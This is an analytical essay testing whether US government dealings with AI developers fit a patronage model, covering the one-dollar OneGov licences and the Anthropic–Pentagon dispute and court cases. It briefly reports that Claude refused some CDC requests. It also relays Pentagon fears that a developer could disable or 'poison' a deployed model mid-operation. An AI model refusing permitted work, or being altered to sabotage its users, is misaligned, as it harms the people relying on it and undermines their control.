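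Reviewers can help a company by taking its application first, even if they approve nothing that they would otherwise have rejected. Politicians elsewhere have varied the pace of approvals for electoral reasons. In *Enforcement Process Tracing* (2018), Bozçağa and Holland found that Turkish towns issued about twice as many building permits in the month before a local election as in the same month of other years. The extra permits suggest that mayors wanted votes, but not that they checked how each builder voted.

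Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, fits the patronage model worst. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has pressed for national AI legislation by the end of 2026. If such a law displaced state rules, it would relieve every developer that had to follow them, including those that had given officials nothing. A company would therefore have less reason to offer private favours for it than for a contract that its rivals could not share. An official who benefits from a company's software also cannot provide an act of Congress in return. Companies that want pre-emption have more reason to lobby for it together.

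### Forbearance as a political favour

Forbearance is an official's deliberate choice not to enforce a rule that the state could enforce. Holland's definition in *Voting for Forbearance* (2015) also requires that the politician be able to reverse the choice, which excludes amnesties because the state gives up its right to punish. In *Forbearance* (2016), Holland argues that poor enforcement can be deliberate, because politicians withhold sanctions to win votes as well as for private gain. Scholars had mostly blamed it on a shortage of money or weak control over bureaucrats.

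Forbearance is useful as a favour because it is reversible. Holland told PAW, Princeton's alumni magazine, that people who benefit from forbearance receive housing or income as "a political favor" rather than as an entitlement, which leaves them exposed to politicians' whims.

Holland's evidence comes from Bogotá, Lima and Santiago, where she interviewed about 75 local politicians and 200 bureaucrats between 2011 and 2013. The favours were large. According to her *Why all the illegal street vending*, vendors in Lima valued the right to sell on central streets at about $1,560 a year, while the city's largest formal welfare programme paid poor families about $115. In Bogotá, mayors began to draw their strongest support from poor voters in 2003, and police operations against vendors then fell sharply, although the police budget grew. In Lima, where each district elects its own mayor, poor districts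 carried out fewer operations than rich ones, even though they often had more vendors.

Holland saw the same trend in Santiago, where a single well-trained police force covers the whole city, so the pattern is harder to attribute to poor districts having less money for enforcement. In the appendix to *Forbearance*, Holland reports that officials in Santiago's districts thought police corruption, such as vendors paying the police to look away, played little role. They expected a mayor to lose support by enforcing the law in a poor district and to gain support by enforcing it in a richer one. The samples are small. Holland urges substantial caution about her statistical model of 34 Santiago districts, and Farah's (2022) review of Holland's book *Forbearance as Redistribution* makes a similar point about an analysis with 36 observations.

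Holland studied squatting by following cases from the occupation of land to the eviction, to find the stage at which enforcement stopped. In Lima, she estimated that the attorney general's open cases covered about 4,500 illegal occupations, and officials reported 212 legal evictions. Those evictions cleared military land, a mining concession and the site of a wholesale market. Evictions that required the cooperation of local mayors "almost never proceeded". This suggests that enforcement stopped with the mayors, but the evidence is not conclusive, because Holland could not find out how many court cases had ended in an eviction order. The courts were also so slow that most cases ended with a negotiated transfer of the land to the squatters.

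Voters noticed what politicians chose to enforce. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 percent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25 percent for a candidate who planned to enforce it.

Holland distinguishes forbearance from clientelism. A politician can openly spare a whole class of people, whatever their loyalties, as President Obama did in 2012 when he suspended the deportation of young immigrants. In most of her evidence on street vendors, mayors likewise held back enforcement across whole districts. Forbearance becomes clientelist when a politician reserves it for supporters. Holland illustrates this with a remark ascribed to the Brazilian president Getúlio Vargas: "For my friends, everything; for my enemies, the law." Bardhan and Mookherjee add that politicians who want to enforce selectively have a reason to keep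 enforcement weak in general. A strict rule that officials seldom apply lets them grant exemptions as favours, which they could not do if they repealed it.

Holland's explanation for the mayors' behaviour does not easily apply to AI companies. Street vendors are poor, and many voters sympathise with them. She expects voters at every income level to reject forbearance that mainly benefits the rich. An official who lets a large developer fail to meet a legal requirement is therefore probably not doing it to please voters. The official may be short of staff, think the requirement pointless, or want to keep something the developer provides.

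### An invented example

In an invented case, a federal office must test each major new model for dangerous capabilities and publish a report within 90 days of the model's release. In March, a developer gives the office's staff early use of an unreleased model, and they come to rely on it for their daily work. In June, the deadline for a report on the developer's current model passes. The office publishes nothing and does not explain why, and the developer keeps selling the model.

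The two events could easily be unrelated, even though they look like a trade. The office may be one of the small, overextended teams that LawAI describes. Its testers may also have set aside the current model because the unreleased one seemed more dangerous. Before calling this patronage, an investigator would have to show discretion, contingency, repetition, and a return that would not have come otherwise.

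For this to be an exchange, both sides must have had a choice. If the developer gives early access to every government tester under published terms, it is a programmatic benefit. If the office had nobody to run the tests, it did not choose to miss the deadline. The investigator could check this by following the report through the office, as Holland followed evictions through Lima's bureaucracy. If the testers finished a draft in May and the director then set it aside, a shortage of testers would explain very little of the delay.

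Contingency is harder to prove. An email offering access in return for a missed deadline would prove it, but few people would write one. The investigator could look instead at how the developer responded when the office did its job. Suppose the office had published a critical report the year before, and the developer had cut off its access a week later for no technical reason. That would be much better evidence than the short gap between March and June. If the access had continued unchanged, the suspicion of a deal would be much weaker, though the two sides might have reached an understanding since then.

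The exchange must also recur, or both sides must expect it to. The investigator would look for a second exchange with the next model, or an arrangement that made one likely, such as access that came up for renewal shortly after each report was due.

Finally, the investigator must show that the office would have met the deadline without the favour. If the office misses 40 percent of its deadlines for developers that give it nothing, a single missed deadline is unremarkable. Even three misses in a row for one developer would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), assuming the misses were independent. If the office dealt with ten developers and each had three deadlines, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one would escape all three reports by luck. A run of misses would be much harder to attribute to chance if it began when the developer granted access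 and ended when it withdrew access, while the office's record with other developers stayed the same.

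## Were the one-dollar AI licences for US agencies a patronage favour?

The same tests apply to a real case, the one-dollar licences of 2025. They came from companies that the US government might one day regulate, and they were worth a great deal at list prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, arranged them under a programme called OneGov. According to Government Executive (2026), GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to win discounts by treating the government as one customer. Many OneGov deals cover ordinary software from companies such as Adobe.

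### The offers and what replaced them

GSA (2025) announced the first of the cheap AI deals on 6 August. Any federal agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for a year for $1. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum encouraged other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead". Six days later GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude for $1, to Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies. On 21 August GSA added Google's Gemini at $0.47. Elon Musk's xAI then offered its Grok models for $0.42 for 18 months, and GSA said xAI would also supply engineers to help agencies use them.

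Reports differ on whether the prices were per agency or per user. A GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that $1 covered everyone in an agency, whether it had 1,000 users or 5,000. Gemini's price was also per agency. The documents conflict on Claude. GSA's announcement gave the price as $1 per agency, and the order sheet from the reseller, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, gave it per organisation. But GSA's *OneGov IT*, a later list of current discounts, gave it as $1 per user, as did Robles (2026) in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*. The announcement and the order sheet are better evidence of the original terms. GSA may have changed the unit later or made a mistake in its list.

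An agency with 50,000 staff would pay $1 if the price covered the whole agency, or $50,000 if it applied to each user. Both are far less than the $9.55 million it would have paid under GSA's earlier contract, which charged $191 per user for a year of ChatGPT. However, the order sheet limited the Claude offer to the Haiku and Sonnet models, leaving out Anthropic's larger ones.

The cheap year ended differently for different products. The last column below comes from GSA's *Buy SI* price table, which the agency updated on 25 November 2026.

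| Product | First price | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency, later listed as per user | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

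OpenAI now charges by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. There is no minimum spend for agencies, and OpenAI waived a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The deal also covers state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then switched to similar terms (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its original price twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

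GSA also runs its own platform, USAi, where federal employees can try models from several developers. It was free when GSA launched it in August 2025, but by September 2026 agencies had to pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). USAi was never a favour from a developer, because GSA decides what agencies pay. It does make it easier for agencies to leave a developer, because they can switch between models on the platform without a new contract.

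### How much the government saved

GSA puts OneGov's savings at about $1.68 billion by September 2026, including about $1.4 billion from AI deals. GSA says the AI deals had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. When the total stood at $800 million, MeriTalk reported that GSA leaders said most of it was cost avoidance. Cost avoidance is money that agencies would otherwise have spent, so the size of the saving depends on what GSA assumes they would have bought.

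GSA did not say how it calculated the totals, but its spokesperson's comparison with the old price of $191 suggests that it counted the difference between the old and new prices as savings. By that method, an agency that gives ChatGPT to 1,000 people for $1 has saved $190,999. The $1.4 billion works out at $400 for each employee with access, about twice the old price of ChatGPT, so GSA is presumably counting several products per employee, more than one year, or products with higher list prices.

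This probably overstates what the government gained, because many agencies would never have bought so many licences at full price. If an agency would have paid for 100 people and gave the tool to 1,000 instead, it saved $19,100. Access is also different from use. Birgit Smeltzer of GSA said in May 2026 that more than 120 orders had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people. OpenAI counted over 1 million users across federal, state and local government, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA who defends the deals, offered a better standard in FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. She said a deal is good only if you get something you need for less than you were willing to pay.

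How the licences are counted also affects how good a favour they were. Officials can take credit for the list price of every licence, while the developer bears only the cost of actual use. The licences resemble the Peronists' bags of food in this respect.

### Looking for a condition

Under their terms, the one-dollar licences were a programmatic benefit, like Thailand's health cards, rather than a patronage favour. Every participating agency could order at the published price, whether it had helped or opposed the company. The Claude order sheet left out the military, but eligibility depended on published categories (civilian agencies, Congress and the courts), not on who had been helpful.

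Rival firms also made nearly identical offers, which by Hicken's signs suggests that any conditions attached to them were weak. FedScoop observed that prices seemed to fall with each deal as companies undercut one another. A threat by OpenAI to cut off an agency would have had little effect, because the agency could have ordered Claude or Gemini for a dollar or less.

The developers did monitor their customers in one respect. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected them to use data from the promotional period to set renewal prices. A company can use such data to estimate how much an agency might pay, but not to learn whether the agency's officials support the company. No other monitoring is known, but that is only weak evidence against patronage, because companies can learn of many regulatory decisions from the news.

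The way the offers ended is better evidence of whether they were patronage. OpenAI and Anthropic each ended their one-dollar price for all agencies at once, and Google kept its price for all of them. There is no public sign that a developer cut off an agency for making a decision the developer disliked. Anthropic even extended and then renewed its offer while fighting the Pentagon in court.

These tests compare one agency with another, so they could miss a bargain with the administration as a whole. Singapore's government rewarded entire blocks of flats, and a company might likewise give the entire government cheap software in return for friendly policy. The companies wanted goodwill. FedScoop noted that technology executives had spent months trying to improve relations with the White House and influence policy before the deals. OpenAI presented its offer as support for the administration's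 AI Action Plan in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), and Musk thanked President Trump by name in GSA's announcement of the Grok deal.

The administration released the AI Action Plan in late July, before OpenAI's offer, so the one-dollar licences can't have persuaded it to adopt the plan. They could have been a reward for the plan or an attempt to influence later decisions. To show either, an investigator would need evidence that the companies would have raised their prices if policy had turned against them.

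Security approval is the closest thing in the record to a return favour from officials. GSA began to give AI companies priority in FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking the security of cloud services. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which were offered through OneGov, then received approval at the programme's "Low" level. Faster approval is valuable, but GSA gave priority to AI companies as a group, and it had an obvious reason to speed up approval of tools it wanted agencies to use. The suspicion of patronage would be stronger if similar AI companies without a OneGov discount had waited longer for the same check.

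### A low first price as a way to sell software

A company can have a good commercial reason to sell a year of software for a dollar. The low price helps it win customers, and it expects to earn more from them later. Economists call this penetration pricing, and it works especially well when there is lock-in, meaning that customers would find it difficult or expensive to leave.

Suppose a rival's equivalent product costs *r* per user each year, and moving to it would cost the agency *s* per user once, in retraining and rebuilt workflows. If the agency expects to need such a product for *n* more years, it will stay with its present supplier as long as the yearly price *p* satisfies:

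*p* ≤ *r* + *s* / *n*

If switching would cost a customer $100 and the customer has two years of use ahead, the supplier can charge up to $50 a year more than its rival, which helps it recover its first-year losses. The low first price also brings in customers who would never have tried the product at full price. When several firms expect such profits, each will cut its first price to win the customer first, which would explain the drop from $1 to $0.25.

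A voter in Stokes's model stays with the party because it would stop giving him food if he left, but the agency in this example stays because leaving is expensive. The supplier therefore doesn't need to know how the agency's officials have treated it, and it raises the price for friends and critics alike.

Several critics think the companies were trying to make agencies dependent on their products. "They're trying to lock me into their product," said Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, in FedScoop's review of the first year. He feared that agencies would build their work around a product and then be unable to leave when the price rose. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* argues that the one-dollar prices entrench the companies in government, make it difficult to switch suppliers, and disadvantage smaller firms that can't afford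 to sell so cheaply. It compares the companies with IBM, Oracle and Microsoft, which became hard to replace in the same way.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, thinks habit ties agencies to one product even though the deals may not do so technically. She said she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account and the projects in it. She also pointed out that federal procurement rules warn against below-cost entry prices, and advised agencies to secure renewal terms early because the leverage they have now will not last past renewal.

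In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) treats the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s as a precedent for the one-dollar licences. Dudley draws the same lesson from both, that there is no such thing as a free lunch.

Ask Sage, a competitor, challenged the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deals before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports its allegations that the deals bypassed competition, broke pricing and security rules and risked vendor lock-in. In December 2025 GAO dismissed the complaints about ChatGPT and Claude without deciding whether the allegations were true. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had added the offers to a contract Carahsoft already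 held, and that GAO does not review changes of that kind.

GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or creates lock-in. It says in its FAQ that agencies choose their own products and must still obtain quotes and follow the usual ordering rules. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. Her colleague Lawrence Hale said GSA had deliberately put time limits on the early deals. Murphy said an agency would have to pay for integration and maintenance even if it had bought the licences at full price.

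A trial is a sensible way to buy an unfamiliar product, but it protects the buyer best when the later price is known. In August 2026, about a month before three of the deals were due to end, Carahsoft's website told Gemini customers only that they would have to renew at a price per user, and gave Claude customers a deadline but no price. Even an industry group whose members include Google Cloud and Microsoft asked the government to publish expiry dates, expected price rises and the participating agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026).

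### Which explanation fits better

The renewals so far support the first half of the commercial explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic gave agencies a nearly free year and then began to charge for use. Agencies can't easily predict the new bills, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Even with a 50 percent discount, agencies would also pay more if the list price rose.

The second half, that agencies are now paying extra because they can't leave, is unproven. They pay well below the companies' standard prices, although a customer of the government's size would expect a discount anyway. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity still cost less than a dollar per agency, which should limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. It would help to know what share of agencies kept paying for ChatGPT after 30 September, and whether those that had used it most were the least willing to consider a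 cheaper rival.

The evidence supports penetration pricing, probably with some hope of political goodwill, much better than it supports patronage. Nothing public shows that the price depended on how officials treated the company. Even without a bargain, the licences could weaken regulation if officials become reluctant to act against a product their own staff rely on.

The one-dollar licences could also make patronage easier later. OpenAI's head of government sales, Felipe Millon, told FedScoop that the company can quote prices to individual agencies, and that large ones are likely to get better prices than commercial customers. A published discount is the same for every agency, but the company chooses whether to offer an agency a lower price privately. An agency that had come to depend on the product would have more to lose if the company refused to offer one.

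## What happened when a developer refused the government an exemption?

If favours depend on support, a side that withholds its part of the bargain should be punished for it. The one-dollar licences were a weak test of this, because neither the agencies nor the developers openly refused each other anything. In the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift its last restrictions on military use of its Claude models, and Anthropic refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to label it a supply chain risk, which lets officials keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Two federal courts have since disagreed about why the government did this. The reason matters to the patronage model because any customer may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, without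 meaning to punish it.

### From negotiation to blacklist

The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that both sides mostly accept. Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed even offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

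In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Both sides also argued their case in public.

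When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

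Trump posted his order at 3.47 p.m. the next day. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the label and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. GSA, the purchasing agency that had arranged the one-dollar licences, removed Anthropic's models from its USAi platform the same day.

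Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

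The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should not forbid operations that the law allows. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael called Anthropic's terms an attempt to gain an "operational veto". He later said that the company's leaders had told a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. A commander who has to call a supplier during an operation has a serious problem, even if the supplier usually agrees.

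Michael also feared that Anthropic would stop Claude from working if the company disapproved of an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael also complained that Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and grown more hostile in the press.

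Anthropic had an answer to each of the practical concerns.

| Pentagon's concern | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| The restrictions give a supplier a veto over lawful operations | They are contract terms, which the company has no technical means of enforcing |
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users ask |
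| A new version could contain hidden changes | The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before using it |
| An executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation | Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use |
| Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem |

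The government's lawyers eventually stopped relying on the danger of a shutdown during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version of Claude. That argument is harder to dismiss, because training shapes how a model behaves and no set of tests covers every situation. But the same is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals. The remaining difference was that the Pentagon said it did not trust Anthropic.

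### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its agreement to supply the Pentagon. In a memo to staff, which the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its limits. This is an allegation about the Pentagon's motive, made by a party to the dispute.

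The terms of OpenAI's agreement could help to show why the Pentagon refused Anthropic's. If the Pentagon accepted the same two restrictions from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, the restrictions can't have been the real problem, and political loyalty is a likelier explanation. If OpenAI instead allowed every lawful use and relied on its own technical safeguards, the Pentagon applied the same rule to both companies.

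The evidence is mixed. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in new contracts, so an agreement made in late February should have contained it. But OpenAI's principles of July 2026 include limits similar to Anthropic's two, although they came five months later and are not contract terms. Judge Lin's order mentions the safety layer only as something the two sides had "allegedly agreed to", without describing its contents.

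About two months after the blacklisting, the Commerce Department announced that it would test powerful models from three other developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Their agreements with the government were for testing and do not show what the companies would let the military do.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under the newer one to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

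| | Law first passed in 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | 26 March: the judge blocks the label and the wider bans | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Finding on motive | The government was retaliating for public criticism | The Pentagon was responding to the refusal of a contract term |

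In San Francisco, the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. Its lawyers said the risk would have been identical. They added that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the government acted only when the company refused the Pentagon's terms.

Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and recorded no supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened to apply the label after the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. Michael was also the negotiator, although Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for distrusting the company. Lin concluded that the government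 had punished protected speech. The government's lawyers also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took a different view of the motive, holding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting regulation. It also found the security concern reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Bot Mutiny recounts that the majority held the 2018 law requires no bad motive,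 because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", meant deceptive acts and could not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

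The two findings on motive can be reconciled because the courts reviewed different acts. Lin considered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors as well as the label. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The Pentagon could have dropped Claude over a contract term, while Trump and Hegseth added wider penalties because they resented the company's publicity.

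On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain, but Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing the wider bans.

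### Agencies come back for Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump wrote that the government "will not do business with them again". The company restricted access because of the model's hacking abilities, giving it only to selected organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences. Anthropic briefed senior officials, later gave some agencies access, and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

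Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes an administration divided by its agencies' different needs. One official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's tools. The Energy Department, for example, worries about Chinese attacks on the electric grid and has little reason to care about limits on weapons. Lin's March order had made such dealings lawful but did not require any agency to seek them. Press reports cited in her August ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying Mythos. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the supply chain label.

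Anthropic did not require the government to drop its punitive label before using Mythos, whereas a developer acting as a strict patron would have. Anthropic may still have hoped to win back goodwill. A second official complained to Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was succeeding. If so, Anthropic was trying to gain influence with a gift, but this was not an exchange because Anthropic set no condition and got no known return.

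Some officials remained hostile, or at least wary. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal centre that tests AI models. It then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still being brought on board when the department replaced him. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

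Burns's link to Anthropic is an obvious possible reason, given the dispute. If it was the reason, officials extended the punishment to someone who no longer worked for the company. But the department may simply have preferred Fall's experience of running a government science office. Officials almost certainly knew who Burns's last employer was when they chose him, so an investigator would want to know what they learned about him afterwards.

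### Punishment of a disloyal client

On this reading, the government is the patron, which controls contracts and clearances, and Anthropic is the client that failed to repay them. This fits the public language of Hegseth, who accused the company of "betrayal" and promised the Pentagon "a better and more patriotic service", and of Trump, who called it a "radical left" company. The reading also explains why the ban reached agencies that had no interest in autonomous weapons, since a patron who punishes one client in public warns all the others.

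Hegseth told Amodei to his face what would happen if he refused. Investigators of patronage rarely find a condition stated so clearly. But Hegseth demanded a change to a contract, and buyers attach conditions of that kind to most purchases. The case counts as patronage only if the government's favours depended on political support, and the best evidence that they did is the hostile language and Amodei's own suspicion.

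Loyalty also doesn't explain the timing, because the administration gave Anthropic its $200 million agreement in July 2025, when the company's views on regulation were well known. The punishment also didn't last as it should have under the patronage model. The Peronist organiser in Argentina said that a client who betrayed her was dead to her forever, but Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation. A patron might forgive a client whose help it badly needs, but in that case the threat of permanent exclusion was never very credible.

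### A customer insisting on its terms

The Pentagon was entitled to refuse Anthropic's conditions, and Lin accepted that it could choose any supplier. Hegseth's January order applied to AI contracts in general, which suggests that he wanted the clause itself and did not invent it to trap one company. This reading explains the deadline and the end of the contract without reference to loyalty. It also explains why the energy and cyber-defence agencies, which did not object to the two restrictions, were willing to deal with Anthropic again.

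It does not explain the scale of the response. A dissatisfied customer can let a contract lapse, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon instead bypassed ordinary procurement channels and invoked a rarely used law, as Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes. The government's best answer is that contractors build Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon could stop buying it directly and still depend on it. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that a clean break was quicker than checking every contractor's use. This justifies keeping Claude out of military systems, but gives no reason for a housing regulator to stop using it, or for a defence contractor to stop using it in unrelated commercial work.

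### Coercion outside any exchange

A patron who takes back a favour leaves the client roughly where he would have been without it, and a man who loses his city job can look for another. Hegseth's order went further. It told private companies to shun Anthropic, which would have left it worse off than a firm that had never sold anything to the government. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from military-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute.

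The threats to compel supply and to bring criminal consequences were also coercion. The conservative magazine National Review's commentary *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying" and argued that nobody seriously believed Anthropic might sabotage the military. Continued negotiation fits this reading, since threats are usually meant to get an agreement. Lin thought the government would probably have made a quiet deal once it had punished the company in public.

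Coercion explains less of what happened in April, when the White House moved towards Anthropic although the company had kept its two restrictions. The apparent reason was that agencies wanted a model they could not easily get elsewhere. At the height of the dispute, an official had told Axios that talks continued only because "these guys are that good". Anthropic therefore had bargaining power, but not enough to make the Pentagon accept its terms.

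The evidence fits a contract dispute that turned into coercion better than it fits patronage. The government did make its treatment of Anthropic conditional, but nobody has shown that the condition was political support, or that the two sides had an earlier understanding about such support that Anthropic could have broken.

The outcome also affects how an investigator should interpret exemptions that other developers grant. An exemption is a favour only if the developer is free to refuse it. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that lifts its restrictions for the Pentagon may be trying to win goodwill or may be afraid to refuse.

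## Who is the patron when the government decides who gets a model?

In their chapter of Kitschelt and Wilkinson's edited volume on clientelism, Luis Fernando Medina and Susan Stokes call a patron's control of resources an economic monopoly if it survives a change of government and a political monopoly if it comes with office. A developer has an economic monopoly if it is the only one with a powerful model, and an official has a political monopoly if no one else can license that model.

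Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what one customer could do with Claude. From April 2026, the administration and the developers also bargained over which customers could use the strongest models. Only a party that can refuse access can act as a patron in this bargaining, and that power shifted between the companies and the government during the year.

### Anthropic's partner list

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, the company itself chose who could use the model. It named 11 outside organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and promised these organisations up to $100 million in free usage (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports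 that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos when Dario Amodei met White House officials on 17 April.

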